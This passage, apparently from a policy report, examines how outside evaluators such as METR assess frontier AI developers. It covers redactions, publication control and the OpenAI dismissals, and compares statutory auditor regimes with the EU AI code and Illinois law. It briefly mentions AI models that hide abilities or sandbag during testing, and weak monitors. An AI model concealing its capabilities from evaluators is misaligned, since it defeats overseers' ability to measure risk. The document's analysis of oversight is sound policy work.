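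METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

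Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right in the first paragraph of the report, saying that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

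METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, but said it had covered every redaction that mattered for its conclusions, in the table or in the text.

Readers therefore know much more about the gaps in this report than they did about those in METR's work for OpenAI, but they still cannot see the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can use it to make their own.

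This weakens some of METR's conclusions more than others. The published benchmark analysis gives readers an independent reason to believe that progress has sped up, although the lowest figure, 1.1, would mean hardly any speedup. The conclusion about bottlenecks is harder to assess because it depends on whether METR looked in the right places and understood what it saw. Mowshowitz, who found the report's overall picture convincing, regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on this point. Whether a bottleneck exists matters a great deal for predicting how fast AI will improve over the next year.

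The assessment is also a weak test of whether Anthropic would allow a damaging conclusion to be published. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. The main finding was still awkward for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down.

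### What Anthropic had said in August

A second METR report, published the same day under the same redaction terms, was a harder test. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had told the public in August about the same subject. Anthropic had also given METR a private version of that risk report, which differed from the public one.

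Anthropic had said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

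Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was whether the true figure was above or below two. Those omissions mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

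The wording of the private report was non-public information, so Anthropic could have had METR remove the comparison. OpenAI had done that with METR's comparison of two versions of its paper on gpt-oss. Anthropic let METR publish the comparison, and the public learned from it that the company had been less sure in private than in public. This is good evidence that a developer with a broad redaction right will sometimes allow an embarrassing comparison to be published. But the two companies made opposite decisions about similar material, which shows how much publication depends on the developer's choice.

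### The request from the House of Commons

On 27 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. A week later the company refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, explained in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers.

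White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic's agreement gives those conclusions some support because the company has seen all the evidence, but it does not help outsiders check that evidence.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He recognised the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

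Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure. The reasons in White's letter explain why Anthropic would not want competitors to read the full report. They would justify keeping it from the committee only if Anthropic thought the committee might leak it, which White did not claim. That worry would have some basis, because every additional reader makes a leak more likely and a parliamentary office may be less secure than an AI company. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members or a technical adviser read the report on its premises.

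Anthropic also has two motives for secrecy. If the information would help rivals build stronger models sooner, keeping it secret fits the company's public call for a slower pace and also protects its lead. White's letter gives both reasons, and an outsider who has not seen the material cannot tell which was the main reason for a particular redaction.

METR accepted a redaction right so that it could publish, and that right has helped limit what a legislature can see. METR presumably could not give the committee a copy without Anthropic's consent, and neither letter mentions a legal power to demand one.

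### The dismissals at OpenAI

Developers can also influence a report through the employees who talk to the evaluator. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in late August, relied partly on such conversations. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI about the attack. The letter cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR's investigation.

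At the start of October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

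The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in response. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), another Associated Press report, gives both their account and OpenAI's. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies, but it did not describe what any of them had done. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

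Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He answered that talking to METR was his job. He was the company's technical contact for the investigation, so his job did require some communication with METR.

Balesni, by contrast, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Chan reports no separate explanation for Wang.

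Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator may still send it a document the company has not cleared, and OpenAI could treat that as a breach of trust whatever the employee's motive. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures have embarrassed it. OpenAI's statement is too general for outsiders to tell which happened here, if either did.

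Several facts that would help settle the matter are not publicly known: what Korbak told METR, whether OpenAI objected to the content or to the channel he used, and whether he had permission. It is also unclear whether METR was the outside organisation mentioned in the press, or whether contact with METR played any part in the other two dismissals. An NDA with METR would restrict what METR could pass on, but it would not necessarily allow any OpenAI employee to send METR anything.

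The dismissals may affect later evaluations even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The researchers wrote that communications about their departure had chilled a culture in which staff spoke freely about safety. They are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a measurement of such an effect. But their fear is reasonable, because employees who cannot tell which of Korbak's actions crossed a line have reason to be especially cautious. They may answer an evaluator's questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. Readers would have no way of noticing, because METR can report a developer's redactions but not what employees never told it.

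### The reports that nobody has seen

The public knows about these cases because METR published something or the people involved spoke publicly. If a developer blocked a report entirely, the NDA could also prevent the evaluator from saying so. METR's confidentiality rules cover its relationships with AI companies as well as the information they provide, so even the existence of a project may be secret (METR, 2026).

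The list of past evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes no report on an xAI model, although METR says that xAI has given it access. METR may have published a short result elsewhere, or used the access for research that was never going to lead to a report. But a list of published work would look the same if a developer had blocked a report, so we can't learn from it how often developers do this.

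The cases do establish that developers sometimes allow unfavourable findings to be published. These findings include the weak monitors and the threshold that Anthropic may have crossed. In another example, from May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the employee survey that Anthropic relied on for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, among other faults.

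The cases give less support to the view that publication review is harmless. METR is well known and takes no payment from developers, so a developer that tried to change METR's conclusions would risk a public dispute. A smaller evaluator that depends on fees from the same companies might agree to the changes. METR's experience is probably close to the best an evaluator can currently expect, and even METR had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

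Where the deletions are known, they removed evidence and context but not the stated conclusions. How much this matters depends on how far readers can trust the evaluator's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of loss-of-control risk is too young for readers to rely on judgments when they can't see the evidence behind them. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If she is right, a conclusion without its evidence is worth less in this field than in one where every competent examiner would apply the same test. METR's uncertainty about how to interpret the redacted Anthropic evidence supports her argument.

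Announcing an evaluation before it starts would make suppression easier to detect. OpenAI named its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Apollo and Transluce have both promised public reports, though with redactions. Outsiders will therefore know to ask why if either report does not appear.

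## How statutes bind outside examiners in other fields

Because Anthropic had agreed to allow it, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. A British company's auditor needs no such agreement, because the law requires the auditor to report missing information and the company cannot contract out of that duty. Other laws give rights and duties to reviewers of financial firms, researchers who use government data, and auditors of large online platforms.

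### The company auditor

Every British company must have an auditor check its annual accounts unless it is exempt, for example because it is small or dormant. Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives the auditor a right of access "at all times" to the company's books and accounts. The auditor may also demand any explanations they think necessary from officers, employees, British subsidiaries and anyone else who holds the records. People who have left the company must answer questions about their time there. The main exception is legally privileged material, such as advice from the company's lawyers.

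Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on an important point can go to prison for up to two years. Someone who merely stalls faces a fine of at most £1,000, a small sum for a large company. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying one is much more serious. Prosecutors cannot use a person's answers against them, except in a case about misleading the auditor.

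An employee who answers an auditor's questions is therefore obeying the law. OpenAI staff need the company's permission to speak to an evaluator, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal suggests that its limits can be unclear. Section 499 would make it harder for a company to claim that answering an auditor was a breach of trust, though it does not itself protect an employee from dismissal.

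Section 498 requires an auditor who fails to get all the information the audit needs to say so in the report. An auditor who knowingly or recklessly omits this statement commits a crime and faces a fine. Company auditors therefore have a legal duty to disclose limits, while Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to do so.

A company's auditor addresses the audit report to the shareholders and signs it by name, and the company files a copy with a public registrar. The company may leave out the auditor's name if publishing it would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation, but it has no right to edit the opinion. The report contains little secret information because it gives the auditor's judgment on the accounts, and the auditor keeps the underlying evidence private.

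Part 16 also makes it difficult for a company to replace a critical auditor quietly, though it does not prevent the replacement. A company that wants to appoint someone else must generally send the current auditor a copy of the proposed resolution. The auditor may write a reply, which the company must circulate to shareholders unless a court finds that the auditor is using it to publicise defamatory claims. Auditors who leave a listed company, bank or insurer must always state their reasons.

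American law also provides a route to the regulator. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*, sets out a five-step procedure that applies when the auditor of a company with publicly traded securities finds signs of an illegal act.

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
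2. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
3. The auditor reports to the whole board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it in time, and the failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
4. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
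5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not remove this duty.

Private parties cannot sue an auditor over the contents of the auditor's report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send it. The company gets the first chance to report itself, but it cannot prevent disclosure by doing nothing. Transluce's dispute procedure with OpenAI, by contrast, ends with a board committee and has no stated deadlines.

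The main weakness of section 10A as a model is that it is triggered only when the auditor finds an illegal act that affects the accounts, so it would never bring a dangerous but lawful practice to the SEC's attention.

### The skilled person and the financial auditor

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), commission an outside review of a firm they have concerns about. The statutory term for the reviewer is "skilled person".

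The regulator decides what the review should cover. It either appoints the reviewer or has the firm appoint one whom the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm and anyone who has supplied it with relevant services must give the reviewer all the help the reviewer reasonably requires. If they refuse, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction, so the reviewer doesn't have to sue the firm, which usually pays for the review.

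Section 348 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids disclosing confidential information without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it concerns. A breach can lead to up to two years in prison. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Confidential information and privilege* (2015) confirms that this rule binds skilled persons, the outside reviewers of financial firms, even for information they get directly from the firm under review. The regulator may also tell them not to discuss certain matters with the firm.

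Section 348 exempts information that is already public and summaries from which nobody could identify a particular firm or person. Under its disclosure gateway, Treasury regulations also let people pass on confidential information to help a public body do its work. But a skilled person who thinks the public should know about a danger at a named firm has no general right to publish. METR, by contrast, has weaker access but a recognised role in informing the public.

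Auditors of financial firms have a separate right to approach the regulator. Under section 342 of the same Act, an auditor does not breach any duty by giving a regulator information or an opinion if the auditor acts in good faith and reasonably believes it is relevant to the regulator's work. This protection covers a contractual duty of confidence and applies whether or not the regulator asked.

The FCA's *Auditors' statutory duty to report* (2013) notes that Treasury regulations oblige auditors to report certain matters. If the audited firm is a bank or investment firm, its management body must learn of the report at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to tell it. The FCA can disqualify or publicly name an auditor who fails to report, according to Better Regulation's copy of the Act.

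### The sworn or accredited researcher

Some statistical laws let outside researchers study the detailed records that governments hold on people and businesses. These laws bind these researchers to much the same secrecy rules as officials.

Section 23 of title 13 of the US Code lets the Census Bureau take on temporary staff from other public bodies and private organisations, provided they swear to protect its data. A researcher must first submit a proposal showing that the project would benefit the bureau's own work. If the bureau approves it, the researcher goes through a background check and takes a lifelong oath, then works in a secure research centre or over an approved connection. Under section 214, a researcher who leaks the data faces up to five years in prison and a fine.

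A broader provision, 44 U.S.C. 3572, lets federal statistical agencies appoint outsiders as their agents through a contract or special agreement. The agents may use the data only for statistical purposes. An agent who wilfully discloses the data commits a felony under the statute, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 divides approval into more parts. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, accredits the researcher, the project and the processor that prepares the data. Before a public body shares personal information for research, the processor must remove or disguise anything that would identify people. Researchers need suitable qualifications or experience and must complete training, and their projects must serve the public interest. Unlawfully disclosing personal information carries a maximum sentence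 of two years in prison.

Under both countries' schemes, staff check results before they leave the secure setting. They look for details that could identify a person or business, not for conclusions that might embarrass the agency. This review is much narrower than the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

But sworn or accredited status lets researchers use only data that the state already holds. Under the British Act, a public body may share its information but doesn't have to, and neither country's scheme lets a researcher demand anything from a private company. An AI evaluator with this status could study a model that a government institute had obtained, but could not force a developer to hand one over.

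The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a right against the company. Under Article 40, a national regulator can require a very large online platform to give data to researchers the regulator has vetted, for work on systemic risks in the EU. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if complying would expose trade secrets or create serious security problems, but it must propose another way of providing suitable data.

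### The platform auditor

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit, at least once a year, of every online platform and search engine with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

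The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for the next 12 months. After ten consecutive years, the company must use a different auditor. The fee must not depend on the audit's result.

The report ends with an opinion, which is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it will not. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why.

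Article 42 requires the company to send the audit report to the European Commission and its national regulator, and to publish it within three months of receiving it. The public version may leave out confidential information and material that would create security weaknesses, but the regulators get the full text and the company's reasons for the cuts. Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have kept METR's evidence from its competitors but would have had to give it to a regulator.

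The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. But Article 37 gives the auditor no equivalent of the British company auditor's right to respond before being replaced, so a platform that dislikes a negative opinion can hire a different auditor the following year.

### The four models compared

| Question | Company auditor | Skilled person | Sworn or accredited researcher | Platform auditor |
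|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | Statute; the auditor can seek an injunction | Statute, once the regulator commissions a review; the regulator can seek an injunction | The public body that holds the data, which may refuse | Statute |
| For how long? | At all times while in office | As long as the commissioned report takes | The approved project | At least one audit a year |
| Who controls publication? | The auditor writes the opinion and the company cannot edit it | The regulator receives the report, which normally stays confidential | The researcher, after a check for identifying details | The auditor writes the report; the platform may cut confidential material from the public version |
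| Who else may be told? | Shareholders; in the US, the SEC in some cases; for British financial firms, the regulator | Bodies covered by a disclosure gateway | Others approved for the data | The Commission and national regulator, which get the full text |
| What punishes a breach? | Prison for misleading a British auditor; fines for an auditor who hides gaps | A court order against an uncooperative firm; prison for a leak | Prison, up to five years in the US and two in Britain | Fines on the platform of up to 6% of turnover |
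| What protects the examiner? | A chance to address shareholders before being replaced; in the US, no private lawsuits over a report to the SEC | The regulator's control of scope and approval of the appointment | Lawful permission to see the data | A ban on fees that depend on the result |

None of these laws guarantees the examiner a minimum number of days. A company auditor gets enough time because the right of access lasts all year and the company cannot complete its audited accounts without the auditor's report. That requirement protects the auditor's time better than a fixed testing period would.

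### How well the models have worked

The best data on how well outside examiners perform comes from company audits, because in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. Each year it reviews a selection of audits and checks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 it found that the auditor had not done so in 39% of the audits it inspected, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

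These rates probably overstate the problem, since the PCAOB selects many audits for inspection because they are risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. But many of these auditors signed opinions without enough evidence, even though they worked in a mature profession and their clients were legally required to have an audit. Giving AI evaluators a legal right of access would likewise not guarantee that they used it well.

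Brundage and colleagues add that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking, and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. People could misunderstand AI evaluations in a similar way, since even a careful evaluator can miss abilities that a model hides.

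The oldest unsolved problem is that the examined company pays its examiner. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen had reason to keep Enron happy and could end up auditing work it had helped design.

Congress responded in 2002 by adding restrictions to section 10A. An auditor may no longer sell services such as bookkeeping, financial systems design or internal auditing to a company it audits. The lead partner must step aside after five consecutive years in the role. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit as an employee of the firm in the previous year. Independent directors on the audit committee, not managers, hire the auditor and set the fee.

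The company still pays its auditor, however, and Brundage and colleagues write that auditors' dependence on their clients persisted. They cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2020, as a later case in which the wish to keep a large client may have distorted an auditor's incentives.

In Britain, the regulator could in principle avoid this problem because it may appoint the skilled person itself, but it usually leaves the firm under examination to appoint and contract with the reviewer. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* counts 31 reviews that year, and the firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of them. The FCA commissioned eight more in the following three months and contracted directly for none, according to its *Skilled person reviews*. The FCA set the scope every time and approved the firms' choices of reviewer, so firms were not free to choose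 a sympathetic reviewer or limit the review to easy questions.

Eleven reviewing firms did all 31 reviews. The 19 reviews that finished that year cost an average of £2.5 million each, charged to the examined firms. The FCA publishes the number and cost of reviews but not how often they found or missed the problem, and section 348 keeps outsiders from checking the reports.

Platform auditing is newer, and the first reports came out in late 2024. No equivalent of the PCAOB inspects these auditors, so there is no comparable deficiency rate. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, and they had to judge compliance with some duties that have no agreed measure. For example, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. An auditor can confirm that a platform did an assessment much more easily than judge whether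 its conclusions were right. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. This gives the auditor something to test but also lets the platform influence the standard.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to public data, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Two years is a long wait for a researcher, and it would be far too long for an evaluator who needs access in the few weeks before a model's release.

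Aviation shows the risk of giving legal status to examiners whose employer controls their careers. The US Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees represent it in certifying the company's aircraft. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts itself, Brundage and colleagues report. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees in this role perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Embedded AI evaluators don't work for the developer, which should help, but they still depend on it for future access.

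### What would carry over to AI evaluation

Section 342 would be the easiest provision to adapt for AI evaluators. A similar clause could let an evaluator take worrying evidence to a named public body without breaching its NDA, even if the developer had redacted that evidence from the public report. The body would need staff who could understand the evidence, and it would have to be bound by a secrecy rule, such as section 348, that is strong enough to reassure developers.

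The British auditor's duty to report missing information could also be applied to AI evaluators with little change. It would protect evaluators who lack the bargaining power to negotiate the right to report such gaps. The European rule on redactions would complement that duty because the public would learn that something was missing, while a regulator would see what the company had removed and why. The check on researchers' results shows that prepublication review can protect secrets without giving the reviewer control over the conclusions.

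The reporting order and deadlines in section 10A are useful too, but its trigger is not, because a model can have a dangerous ability without anyone having broken a law. A legislature would have to name the findings that trigger reporting, such as a model crossing a set danger threshold or a developer ignoring its own safety policy. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar route for embedded assessments, from a senior employee to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. They would use it for "serious or unresolved concerns", which leaves more to the evaluator's judgment than most auditors would accept in a rule that carries penalties.

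The right of access in section 499 would need rewriting for AI evaluators. Company auditors mostly need records and explanations, but AI evaluators also need to run experiments. A right to inspect "books" would not let them train a model, as the British detection team did to expose sandbagging, or entitle them to a version without safeguards and the computing power to test it. A right to whatever the evaluator thinks necessary would also be riskier than in accounting, because stolen model weights could do more damage than stolen financial records.

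Section 166 depends on a regulator that knows what to ask. If AI had had such a regulator, it could have set a wider scope for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack than the dates and questions OpenAI agreed to. Sworn status would help least with getting access to developers' models, but a government institute could give it to outside specialists so they could study models the institute already had.

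Company audits depend on agreed standards, and AI evaluation has hardly any, so this part of the audit model would not carry over. Investors can use an auditor's short opinion because accountants broadly agree on what it means, and the PCAOB can call an audit deficient because it has rules to judge the audit against. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI auditors, which would set standards subject to government approval and could withdraw accreditation. Such a body could make evaluators more consistent, but it could not write good rules for tests that nobody yet knows how to do well.

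These laws also do not solve the problem of timing. Company and platform auditors mostly examine a past period, and regulators usually call in a skilled person after they have become concerned about something. A platform can launch a new feature without waiting for its annual audit. Copying any of these laws unchanged would give AI evaluators more power to investigate a developer but would not guarantee them time with a model before its release.

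Paying evaluators the way auditors are usually paid could make them less independent. METR and Transluce take no money from the developers they examine, whereas company auditors, platform auditors and most skilled persons are paid by the companies they examine. But philanthropy may not be enough to fund annual reviews of every large developer, especially if each costs close to the £2.5 million average for a skilled person review. A levy on developers, collected and paid out by a public body, would make the industry pay without letting each company choose and pay its own examiner.

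## What AI laws and bills say about outside evaluators

Most AI rules so far that require a developer to hire an outside evaluator give the evaluator no right it could use against the developer. The EU's code of practice and a new Illinois statute have the most detail on what the outsider should receive. The European evaluator tests a model, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows the state's safety rules and the company's own.

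### When the EU's code requires an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that shows companies one way to meet these duties. Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter covers model testing (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

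A company that signs the code promises to do a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Its own staff test the model, and under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test it too, with two exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have passed a full assessment. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause serious harm, and have no other reason to think it more dangerous. A cheaper version of an existing model could meet this test, but a new flagship seldom would, because developers build flagships to beat earlier scores. The developer makes the comparison itself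 and justifies it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

The other exception applies when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It may then rely on its own tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

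This exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it could help a developer that offers poor terms. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. If every evaluator did the same, the developer would have no outside test but could show that it had searched for an evaluator. The code requires developers to give evaluators adequate time and access, but the AI Office would have to find out what the developer had offered.

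### Who qualifies and what they get

An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not specify when a fee amounts to financial dependence. It covers control over conclusions, so a developer could argue that reviewing the text before publication is still allowed.

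The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and proper information security. If they need to see commercial secrets, they must also have agreed to protect them, which in practice means signing an NDA. No public authority licenses or accredits them. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

The access terms in Appendix 3.4 are generous as written. Evaluators should get, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations, its written reasoning, the probabilities it uses to choose words, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering support to fix bugs. Much of this is white-box access, which outside evaluators of closed models have hardly ever had.

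The code does not define what is appropriate in a given case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to fill this gap by matching their three access levels to three standards in the code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. On this reading, AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability would call for AL2 and a step change would call for AL3. The Commission is not bound by this reading, but it would give developers and evaluators a specific proposal to debate.

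The code requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. It gives 20 business days only as an example of what suits most risks and methods, so a shorter test does not automatically breach it. OpenAI has signed the code but gave METR two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5. OpenAI could argue that eight days was enough because SecureBio's tests were ready-made.

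Appendix 3.5 also forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. Otherwise a developer could learn the questions and train its next model on them, which would make later scores meaningless.

### Reports to the regulator and the public

Each signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The chapter's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the signatory to include any available reports from its outside evaluators. When including them, the signatory must respect existing confidentiality obligations and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings.

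These two conditions can conflict. OpenAI's 2025 contract wording requires the evaluator to get the company's approval to publish, so the evaluator does not fully control publication. The confidentiality condition could also give a developer a reason to leave an outside report out of the Model Report. The developer must still describe all results relevant to understanding the risks, and may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

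The AI Office also learns what access the evaluator had, either from the developer or, if the developer arranges it, directly from the evaluator. Hearing from the evaluator is better for the regulator, because the evaluator has less reason to present limited access, such as six days, as adequate, but the developer chooses who reports.

The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the day of release. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The AI Office may therefore not read an evaluator's objections until the public is already using the model.

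### Stronger terms after release

The code's terms are better for evaluators once a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes access to the models' written reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The "similarly safe or safer" exception also applies to this measure.

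Measure 3.5 also contains a safe harbour. The developer may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the developer may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

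Appendix 3.5 has neither the safe harbour nor the 30-day limit, so evaluators who test a model before release must negotiate both. These evaluators arguably need them more, because their results can still affect the decision to release. The developer's best argument for the difference is that they see unreleased products. That justifies some extra secrecy before launch, but it isn't a reason to leave out a 30-day limit that starts on launch day.

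### What signing a voluntary code means

The code is not a law. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

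A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that such a company must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

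A company that signs the code therefore makes a commitment to the regulator. An evaluator that gets five days instead of 20 can complain to the AI Office, but the code gives it no claim of its own against the company. To have one, the evaluator needs the same promise in its contract.

The AI Act itself contains a stronger power. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, demand access to it, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. An appointed expert would have legal backing to request access, much like a skilled person in British finance. But the right of access belongs to the Commission, which decides when to use it. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, so the article does not guarantee a test before each release.

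### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duty on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The Illinois statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Each year, they must hire a third party to audit their compliance with section 10, which contains this duty and related ones. The auditor does not have to test any model, and the audit is not tied to a release, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without learning whether its newest model was dangerous.

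The developer picks the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in AI safety, but does not need a licence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, a restriction the EU's Digital Services Act places on platform auditors, but a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

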